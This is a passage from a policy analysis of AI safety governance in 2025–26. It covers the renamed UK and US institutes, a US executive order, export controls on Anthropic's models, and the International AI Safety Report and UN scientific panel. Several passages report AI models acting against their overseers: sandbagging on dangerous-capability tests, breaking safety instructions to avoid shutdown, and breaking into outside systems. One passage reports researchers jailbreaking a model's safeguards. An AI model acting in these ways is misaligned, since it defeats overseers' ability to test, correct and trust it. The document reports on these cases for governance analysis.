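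The institute has kept working on loss of control since the change. In the letter, Kyle cited Bengio's science report and warned that risks might come from the models themselves, as well as from people who misuse them. In 2026 the institute published findings on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

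Kyle said the institute's work wouldn't change. For frontier risk he was largely right, because Britain had also kept bias off the Bletchley agenda. Rachovitsa disagrees, arguing that the British and American institutes now study only security risks, which she defines as threats to AI systems from outside attackers. That definition doesn't fit Kyle's letter or the British institute's later work. Her complaint about social harms is stronger. She reports that the British institute replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public materials and removed references to unequal outcomes. The programmes Kyle listed can't fully replace that work unless they also get access to unreleased models.

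The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* raised a different concern, that the partnership with the defence laboratory marked a shift towards using frontier AI in defence. A ministry that wants to use a model may be less willing to publicise the model's faults.

In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the technology department and moved the institute again, this time to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. He also appointed Britain's first cabinet-level AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had covered the institute in a more junior post, according to Akin's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026). On the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page, the institute's mission is now to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced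 AI and to develop and test ways of reducing them, with no mention of national security.

### What changed at the American institute

Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside NIST, the federal standards agency. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) assigned CAISI to test commercial AI for "demonstrable risks" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

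| Subject | British institute since February 2025 | American centre since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Included | Included |
| Loss of control | Included, as a possible future risk | Not named |
| Bias and free speech | Excluded | Not named |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | New team with the Home Office | Not named |
| Foreign models | Tests models wherever they come from | Looks for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' models |
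| Foreign regulation | Not named | Opposes "burdensome and unnecessary" rules for American technology |

CAISI's examples are not a complete list, so its staff could still study loss of control, but the word "demonstrable" makes this harder to justify. Rachovitsa points out that risks remain speculative until somebody researches them, so a body that requires proof first may never fund the research needed to produce it.

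Much of the daily work continued. FedScoop judged CAISI's main role to be more or less the same as its predecessor's. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group, MacKenzie was glad that the institute's core mission had survived under a new name. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. According to the James Madison Institute, a think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI have had these agreements since 2024, and other leading developers joined later.

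CAISI runs unclassified tests itself and develops methods with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. It may be too small for this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argues that no federal body has the scale and technical depth to support the administration's AI plans, including its security work, and proposes a new laboratory.

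The change of name probably helped the institute survive. Kraus explains that some Republicans consider "AI safety" a cover for left-wing social policy, so the Trump administration may distrust any discussion of AI risk. Tests for weapons and cyberattacks are easier to defend to these critics. Ó hÉigeartaigh had reasoned similarly after the Paris summit.

### The June 2026 executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company considered it too dangerous to release widely. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The Trump administration, which had promised to keep government out of the industry's way, began writing rules for such models.

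President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up the following process:

1. Officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
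2. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development meets that definition.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as banks and hospitals.

An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version also gave the commerce secretary a consulting role in designing the process. But it does not require the NSA director to consult the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, about the threshold. The NSA, an intelligence agency, therefore has the final say on the threshold, although CAISI had seemed the obvious body to set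 it.

Ministers in Seoul had promised thresholds for severe risk, and a US government body now had orders to set one. The US threshold is much more limited than the ministers described, because it covers only cyberattacks, involves no other countries, and is visible only to a small group. Like the EU's computing threshold, it only determines which models the rules cover.

The order says the framework is voluntary and that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order is still useful groundwork, because any mandatory system would need a government test for when a model has become dangerous.

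### How Anthropic's models went offline

Anthropic released two new models on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 was for trusted partners and used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick barring every foreign national from using either model, including those living in the United States and the company's foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

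Amazon raised the concern after its researchers got past Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) reports that this made the White House worry about China's access to Mythos 5.

Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that all eight models the company tested could write the same demonstration. One of the eight was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, so if Anthropic is right, the ban did not keep this particular ability from China. The company was defending its own product, but its results are specific enough for others to check. It also reports that CAISI tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

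Before the launch, Anthropic had spent weeks testing those safeguards with American officials and the British institute, and nobody had found a general way around them. But three days after the release, the Commerce Department acted on a report from another company.

The US government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, warn it about misuse faster, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a common industry standard.

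It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for rating how serious jailbreaks are. The draft scores each technique on how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Such a scale would have helped in June, when the company and the government had no agreed way to judge whether Amazon's discovery was serious.

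### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, but that cooperating was the best way to reach a wider release. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider release.

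The delay lasted less than two weeks, and no law required it. But OpenAI had just seen the government force its main competitor's best models off the market.

### Is this a licensing system?

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice. He explains his reasoning more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. A government that licenses a product decides what standards it must meet, who can have it early and when it can go on sale. Conner argues that the White House now decides all three for frontier models, without authority from Congress. This system developed in stages, as the order created a voluntary process, the action against Anthropic showed companies what could happen to them, and OpenAI then waited for approval.

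Conner works for a left-leaning think tank, but some on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says its writer predicted, when Trump signed the order, that it would become an involuntary system of approval, and that the prediction was right.

The administration insists that the framework is voluntary. The legal site Just Security adds that the order relies on no statute, so courts would quickly stop any attempt to make licensing mandatory under it. This is a good answer to the claim that the order itself created a licence. It is weaker against Conner's point that companies comply because they fear what else the government could do, because a court has little to review when a company has agreed to a request.

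Conner goes too far when he calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the order. The ban on licensing limits only what officials can do under one section, and the order leaves each department's existing legal powers intact, including the export powers the Commerce Department used. This distinction may not help a developer, since its model goes offline either way.

His evidence also comes mostly from two releases in one month. But in September the White House still wanted a say over early access, as its short-lived request about the British institute showed.

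Outsiders can't settle the question because the administration won't publish the framework. Conner reports that officials finished it in early August and that several senators wrote to ask for details. In October it was still unclear which models it covered and who had been allowed to read it. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

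### What the security framing makes possible

Its greatest advantage is the power to act. The Commerce Department got a frontier model off the market three days after its release. The EU has a published law and a similar power, but by early December it had not publicly restricted any model. A government that could act the same evening would be valuable if a model were about to help thousands of people attack hospitals.

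On the day it disabled the two models, even Anthropic repeated that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process is set out in law, fair, and based on technical facts.

Intelligence agencies also know things that a civilian institute does not, such as which flaws foreign hackers are using. Some secrecy is reasonable because a realistic test of hacking ability could serve as a guide for attackers. The order allows officials to share results with developers where appropriate.

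There is less evidence that the security label brings money. Britain's £100 million came in 2023, when ministers still spoke of safety. In the United States, Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained that the government had neither prepared nor hired experts for its new role, PYMNTS reported. The clearest new resources are the staff and computing power that Anthropic, a company the government is supposed to be checking, promised after the export controls.

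### Secrecy and a shorter list of risks

When a threshold is classified, only the government and perhaps the developer can assess whether a model has crossed it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts this with the EU, whose AI Office can also demand access to a model, but under published legal powers. RUSI thinks governments have good reasons to inspect frontier models, but outsiders cannot see the American criteria. Khan called the American approach an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

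Secrecy makes it hard to tell a security decision from a political one. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company insisted on limits to the Pentagon's use of them for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some people saw the export controls as further punishment. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, couldn't tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about security. Others thought Anthropic had invited the controls by describing its product as dangerous.

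The James Madison Institute fears that a government with a veto over releases could demand other concessions, such as control over models' outputs. Conner gives the example of officials choosing one political party as a trusted partner before an election, but not the other. Neither has happened, but published criteria and a right of appeal would make such abuse easier to detect and challenge. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* objects to vetting altogether because it could slow innovation and protect large companies from new competitors.

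The US list of risks has also shrunk. The new threshold covers only cyberattacks, and CAISI's remit does not name loss of control. A system built to keep dangerous tools from foreign attackers is badly suited to incidents like that summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, because models can do such harm during testing, before any release is reviewed.

RUSI adds that focusing on a few closed models can distract governments from basic protections, such as secure logins and resistance to phishing. Attackers can also do a lot with a widely available model and good software around it. The controls on Fable did not affect models that anyone could already download.

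Security work can be more open than this. The British institute works with the defence ministry and still publishes many of its findings, including results in December 2026 on its hardest cyberattack test. The difference may be that it has no power to stop a release. People will accept some secrecy from a research body more easily than from one that can take a product away.

### Allies without access

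The June directive treated allies and adversaries alike, so a British hospital counted as foreign just as a Chinese spy agency did. SC Media UK reported that Legion, a legal AI start-up, sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access. Lawyers noted that export controls usually set out their restrictions in advance so that businesses can prepare. The Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) reported that Canada's prime minister cited the episode as a reason to diversify.

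A University of Surrey paper advises countries in this position to negotiate guaranteed access with other governments rather than rely on contracts with companies. RUSI expects some countries to build their own models or use Chinese ones that anyone can download, and notes that Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The controls could then defeat their own purpose, because Washington can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

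Allied governments also risk losing the ability to test models. When Britain renamed its institute in 2025, ministers promised to share its research with allies, in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). But to do that research, the institute needs American companies to give it access to their models. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the British institute, although American bodies had received it. ITPro, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-release testing, and that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift.

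Anthropic did not explain its decision publicly. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Conner also could not say whether the unpublished American framework restricts sharing with foreign governments, so Britain has no public assurance that the institute will see the next model in time.

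## How scientific assessment passed from a summit report to a UN panel

Because some tests are classified and access deals are private, most governments have little evidence about frontier AI that they can read themselves. The countries at Bletchley had backed a public report on the science, which continued after their interest in the subject faded. In 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) published its own assessment. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN Panel.

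### The report that began at Bletchley

The International AI Safety Report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. An interim edition came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Two shorter updates followed in October and November 2025, and the second full edition came out in February 2026.

More than 30 people wrote the second edition. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), specialists commented on early drafts covering their own subjects. A complete draft then went to advisers nominated by governments, to senior researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers decided which comments to accept.

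Governments can advise on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* but cannot veto it. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, according to a summary of the report on Bengio's website. The countries included China but not the United States, although many of the writers work at American universities. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text, which makes no policy recommendations and does not bind the governments that supported it. Staff from Britain's AI institute and from Mila, a research institute in Montreal, run the secretariat.

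Because experts in the field disagree about basic questions, the writers give both positions where views differ. Some economists, for example, expect new jobs to replace those lost to AI, while others expect large falls in employment and wages. For each risk, the writers list what has changed since the previous edition and what evidence is missing. They distinguish documented harms, such as fraud, from dangers known mainly through laboratory studies and theory. For the period to 2030, they use four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to faster progress, instead of a single prediction.

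The International AI Safety Report judged in February 2026 that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control with no clear way for people to regain it. It added that systems were improving at relevant skills, such as working autonomously, and that models increasingly distinguished tests from real use. The judgement is fairly reassuring, but these trends give policymakers good reason to keep checking it.

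The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition dropped these subjects to concentrate on risks at the frontier, partly to complement the UN Panel's work. The summits, meanwhile, had widened their agenda.

### How the UN created its own panel

The UN Panel originated separately from the summits. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, traces it to a recommendation from an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General. Governments agreed to create the panel in September 2024, as part of the Global Digital Compact, and then spent almost a year negotiating its rules.

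Countries disagreed about how independent the Panel should be from governments. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the Panel and more influence over nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might steer the experts.

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the Panel 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, but the resolution does not require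 the UN to publish them.

More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel. Secretary-General António Guterres announced his list of nominees on 4 February 2026, and the General Assembly approved it later that month by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Inquirer reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

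The United Nations' meeting record, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, quotes the American delegate calling the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine objected to the Russian expert's links with a state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour but urged the Panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for handling evidence and disagreements. China wanted the Panel to treat help for developing countries as a core issue.

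The rules require one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members elected Bengio, a Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

### Assessment without recommendations

The Panel must produce an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. It can also issue short briefs on particular subjects. It cannot set rules or enforce standards, and it must leave out military AI.

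The co-chairs had to defend these limits when they presented their first report on 1 July 2026. The United States had just allowed Anthropic's Fable 5 back online, and a reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. According to a United Nations transcript, Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. He wanted scientists to establish the facts and governments to decide what they wanted through the Global Dialogue.

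Another reporter pointed to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which had spent decades describing a problem that governments failed to solve. Bengio drew a different lesson from the IPCC, whose summaries had become the subject of political bargaining. Both have a point, because avoiding recommendations may protect the evidence from that bargaining but does nothing to make governments act on it.

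The Panel also finds it hard to assess the science without taking positions on policy. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) identifies the "most urgent governance shift required" as a move from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it. It starts from the premise that the UN is the foremost global forum for such risks and calls a UN platform "one promising option" for talks with frontier developers. These views may be sensible, but they are about policy, and those on the UN's role favour the Panel's own host.

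### What the Panel found

The Panel first met in March 2026. It held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. Ressa said the members wrote the report in about a month and a half. They grouped their findings into seven domains.

| Domain | Main finding | Severe frontier risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI science and trajectories | Progress has not slowed, and testing methods are falling behind | In part |
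| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI built for a single task brings measurable gains where people and infrastructure are ready for it | No |
| Economy | Gains depend on investment in skills, data and new ways of working; forecasts differ by a factor of ten | No |
| Security, systems and environment | AI agents make more kinds of attack possible, and nobody can yet ensure that they stay under control | Yes, alongside energy, water and waste |
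| Human rights, information and democracy | Persuasive AI can weaken people's ability to tell truth from falsehood | No |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | Companion chatbots have spread faster than evidence about their safety, and AI serves most languages badly | No |
| Management, governance and reliability | More than 40 types of governance tool exist, but few have had their real effects measured | In part |

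The Panel's main warning on frontier safety is that AI is improving faster than people can test or control it. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Some models also recognise when they are being tested and may deliberately score badly on dangerous tasks, so a low score may not mean that a model is safe.

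AI agents make this worse because they work with little supervision. In laboratory tests, models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The members concluded that there is no scientific guarantee that an agent will follow its instructions.

Their best evidence of rising danger concerns cyberattacks. Models tested in 2026 reproduced 83.1% of the known software flaws in a standard test, up from 22.6% for the best model a year earlier. Using advanced models, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The Firefox figures are also good news because defenders found the bugs first, but an attacker with the same model could find them too.

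The Panel was less certain about biological weapons. It found that AI is gradually reducing the expertise needed to make dangerous biological agents, but listed the size of the risk among the questions scientists cannot yet answer. Its mandate also excludes military AI, so it does not cover state weapons programmes.

The members also noticed that developers still set their own risk thresholds, even though ministers in Seoul had promised to fill this gap. The Panel can point this out every year, but its mandate bars it from proposing a threshold.

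Severe frontier risk takes up a minority of the report. Two of the eight general findings that precede the seven domains deal mainly with it, one on measuring and governing new capabilities and the other on agents. Most of the rest concerns unequal access, development, rights and information. But the Panel warns in the executive summary that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". No summit declaration since Seoul had put the danger so plainly, though governments signed those declarations and the Panel's members speak only for themselves.

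Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people from different backgrounds had to agree on them. The members say they broadly agree with the report, though not with every point. Their agreement makes the warnings harder to dismiss as the views of one school of researchers. It also means readers can't tell which warnings some members would have liked to strengthen or remove.

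Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, complains instead that the Panel plays down the people behind the technology. He approves of one passage in the Panel's report, which attributes most harm to decisions about design and deployment. His criticism is useful where the members write about models that deceive or "choose", because a reader could forget that a company trained the model and decided to release it. But the report also discusses at length the power of those companies and the need for outsiders to check them.

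### The first Global Dialogue

Governments received the report a few days before they met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Resolution 79/325 allows the Dialogue up to two days a year, alongside an existing UN event. In 2026 that event was the AI for Good summit, run by the UN's telecommunications agency.

*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, puts attendance at more than 3,000 participants, including 163 national delegations and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts it at more than 4,200 participants from over 170 countries. By either count, far more countries took part than had signed any of the summit declarations.

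The programme set aside an hour for the Panel's report, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Ministers then spoke, and further sessions covered AI's opportunities and wider effects, the gap between countries with and without AI, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights.

Safety was therefore one of four subjects. More than 1,500 written submissions came in before the meeting, and Brookings reported that governments were the only group to put help with skills and infrastructure first, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' priorities are reasonable for a country with few computers and no AI industry, but they mean that opening the discussion to every state also moves it away from frontier risk.

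The United States had voted against the Panel and called the Dialogue an overreach, but it still took part at working level. It sent Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The EU's representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

The Geneva meeting produced a summary by its two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, which the rules do not require governments to approve. It prescribed nothing, although Ressa had told reporters that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva". CADE lists the recurring themes as AI divides, infrastructure, human rights, children and international cooperation. People at a Brookings meeting later that month found the Geneva discussion abstract, though several thought it had given developing countries their first real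 opportunity to shape global AI governance.

The next session, in New York in May 2027, could produce more. Its co-chairs must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. This will be the first time the process requires states to negotiate over substance, and a country that wanted to revive the Seoul thresholds could raise them there. The Panel's first comprehensive report is also due in 2027.

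The resolution sets locations for the Dialogue only for 2026 and 2027. When the Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact, in a session that opens in September 2027, it may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The Panel members' terms run until February 2029, so they could outlast the Dialogue, which is supposed to act on the Panel's work.

### How the two reports compare

| | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | UN Panel's preliminary report, 2026 |
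|---|---|---|
| Speed | A year after the previous edition; research up to December 2025 | Written in about six weeks; figures up to May 2026 |
| Scope | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Benefits, risks and effects of non-military AI |
| Who chooses the experts | Governments nominate advisers, but the chair leads a separate writing team | The Secretary-General proposes the members and the General Assembly appoints them |
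| Secretariat | Britain's AI institute and Mila | The UN |
| United States | No adviser | Two members, though the government voted against the Panel |

The UN Panel worked very quickly by the standards of international science. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the IPCC takes six to seven years to complete an assessment, and its counterpart on biodiversity takes three. But those bodies use the time for extensive review. The Panel plans to consult outside experts more widely now that its preliminary report is out, whereas the Safety Report went through several rounds of review before publication, so for now the Safety Report is the better source on disputed technical questions.

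Neither report is fast enough to keep up with events. Both came out before the public learned how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, which is clearly relevant to what each team wrote about control. The short updates and briefs partly remedy this, but the Panel's suggested subjects for its first ones include the environment, child safety and governance tools, not loss of control.

Each body is only partly independent. The Safety Report relies on staff from one government, and its chair makes the final decisions. UN Panel members promise not to take instructions from any government or other source, but their secretariat is part of the UN, and their funding comes from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

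In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the Panel has not made clear how it understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. The Panel's report gives grounds for this criticism, because it lists members by country but not by employer. It also gives the number of meetings they held but doesn't explain how they settled disagreements, although Britain had asked them to publish that. The Panel could easily start by publishing the conflict-of-interest disclosures.

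The UN has a stronger claim to legitimacy than the Safety Report, but the difference is smaller than it seems. The Panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, not many more than the 29 that nominated advisers to the Safety Report, and most UN members have no national on either body. But the UN gives every state a say in who sits on the Panel and a meeting at which to respond, and the co-chairs hold regular exchanges with the General Assembly. The UN also includes countries outside the Safety Report's advisory group, such as Russia, Iran, Pakistan, Egypt and Ethiopia.

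### Whether governments need both

The two reports overlap a good deal. People at the Brookings meeting pointed out that both cover jobs, biological risks, personal autonomy, cyberattacks and deepfakes, and that both find serious gaps in how developers measure and reduce risk before release. The Panel also cites the Safety Report, for instance when it writes that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

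Besides Bengio, the Panel also shares Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir with the Safety Report, where both are senior advisers. Governments should therefore not treat agreement between the two reports as two separate teams reaching the same answer. Bengio's time is also limited, and a small group of experts already writes many of the world's reports on AI risk, including the statements that scientists have issued outside government.

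The best reply is that the reports have different readers. The Panel cites a finding by UN trade officials that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. Those governments can easily ignore a report commissioned at a British summit and run partly from a British security institute. They have a stake in the Panel's report because they voted for it and can question it, and a warning there about loss of control may reach ministries that would never have opened the Safety Report.

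That reply justifies a UN panel, but not giving up the older report. Keeping both is worth some repetition. If only the Panel remained, it would have to find room for frontier risk each year alongside farming, schools and languages, at a UN whose members mostly want help with development. Most countries would again depend on evidence commissioned by others if only the Safety Report remained.

The Safety Report narrowed its subject to make room for the Panel. The arrangement is fragile because it depends mainly on that choice. Resolution 79/325 does not mention the report, and it does not require the Panel to cover frontier risk if the report stops doing so.

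## What meetings of scientists have agreed and who acted on it

Neither the Safety Report nor the UN Panel recommends policies, but some of the same scientists do so in private meetings, including five International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) since 2023. Singapore has twice brought researchers together to agree on what to study, and other events now run alongside the AI summits. None of these meetings can bind a government or a company, so their effect depends on whether anyone with power adopts their proposals.

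### How unofficial talks are supposed to work

Diplomats call such meetings Track 2 and official talks Track 1. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes Track 2 as informal channels where academics, former officials and civil society leaders explore ideas that their governments can't or won't discuss in public. American and Chinese experts have held several such dialogues on AI, sometimes simulating crises to move from general principles to practical questions. The work is slow, and R. David Edelman, a guest on Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), had spent seven years in one dialogue on AI and national security.

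In theory, experts from rival countries work out a technical point that both sides can accept. They explain it to officials at home, who may then use it in a negotiation.

The usual precedent is the Pugwash conferences, which first brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, talks on a nuclear test ban were stuck on how to detect underground explosions. The United States wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, but the Soviet government suspected they would be used for spying. At a Pugwash conference in London in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic stations that would record tremors without foreign staff. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December.

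The two governments still could not agree on the number of inspections. Their 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which the stations were meant to detect. Pugwash's influence is therefore clearer in the negotiations than in the treaty.

Historians disagree about its wider effect. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) argues that contacts between scientists had some influence on Soviet arms policy, but that this influence depended on access to the leadership. Lawrence Wittner's *Resisting the Bomb* (1997) gives more weight to public protest against testing. The Cuban missile crisis had also frightened both leaders. Scientists can supply an idea and a way to get it to officials, but the leaders have to want an agreement.

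### Five dialogues, from red lines to a legal compact

Four scientists started the AI dialogues: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum now runs them.

| Dialogue | Focus | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Unacceptable risks from advanced AI | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
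| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic and existential risks | Red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safety as a global public good | Emergency agreements, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people | Required safety checks, verifiable red lines, systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Legally fixed thresholds, controlled access, screening of DNA orders |

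The first meeting took place near Oxford on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the participants came from the United States, China, Canada, Britain and elsewhere in Europe, and wanted to inform official talks.

In Beijing, the scientists were much more specific. They wanted to prohibit AI systems that could copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reports that the line on cyberattacks covered those causing "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". No one can enforce that wording until it has a figure and a test. The next day, they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials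 and company heads. The organisers say the officials were enthusiastic.

The Venice meeting dealt with how to enforce the Beijing red lines. Developers would have to show their national authorities that a system would not cross them, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. An international body would coordinate emergency responses, and countries could make market access conditional on meeting global standards. The scientists also wanted research into ways to check companies' and states' safety claims. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and a group of policymakers joined them on the second day.

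In July 2025, the scientists issued a statement in Shanghai citing cases in which AI systems had already shown the "capability and propensity" to undermine their developers' control. They again called for red lines, and also for an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Geoffrey Hinton and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh signed the statement, as did a researcher from Anthropic and a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun.

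The London dialogue met at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos. The scientists' full statement appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They warned that groups with minimal resources would within a year gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. They asked governments and developers to jointly set thresholds for testing a model and delaying its release, "through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They also asked for defenders to get early access to dangerous models and for compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

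These requests are more practical than the Beijing red lines, and officials could start work on most of them immediately. But the London statement doesn't use the phrase "red lines", and it mentions loss of control only near the end, as one of the risks ahead. The scientists had shifted their focus towards dangers that governments already treated as security problems. This may make governments more likely to listen, but it gives less attention to the subject of the scientists' earlier statements.

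### What researchers agreed in Singapore

The Singapore meetings had the narrower purpose of deciding what safety researchers should study. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the first, on 26 April 2025. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) explains that a planning committee drafted it from Bengio's science report and existing research agendas, then revised it several times after participants commented.

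The resulting document, known as the Singapore Consensus, has three parts:

- **Risk assessment** covers how to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm. It includes better tests, measurements that others can repeat, and secure ways for outsiders to examine a model without being able to steal it.
- **Development** covers how to build a trustworthy system. Researchers need ways to specify how it should behave, design it accordingly and verify the result.
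- **Control** covers what happens after release, including how to monitor a system and intervene when something goes wrong.

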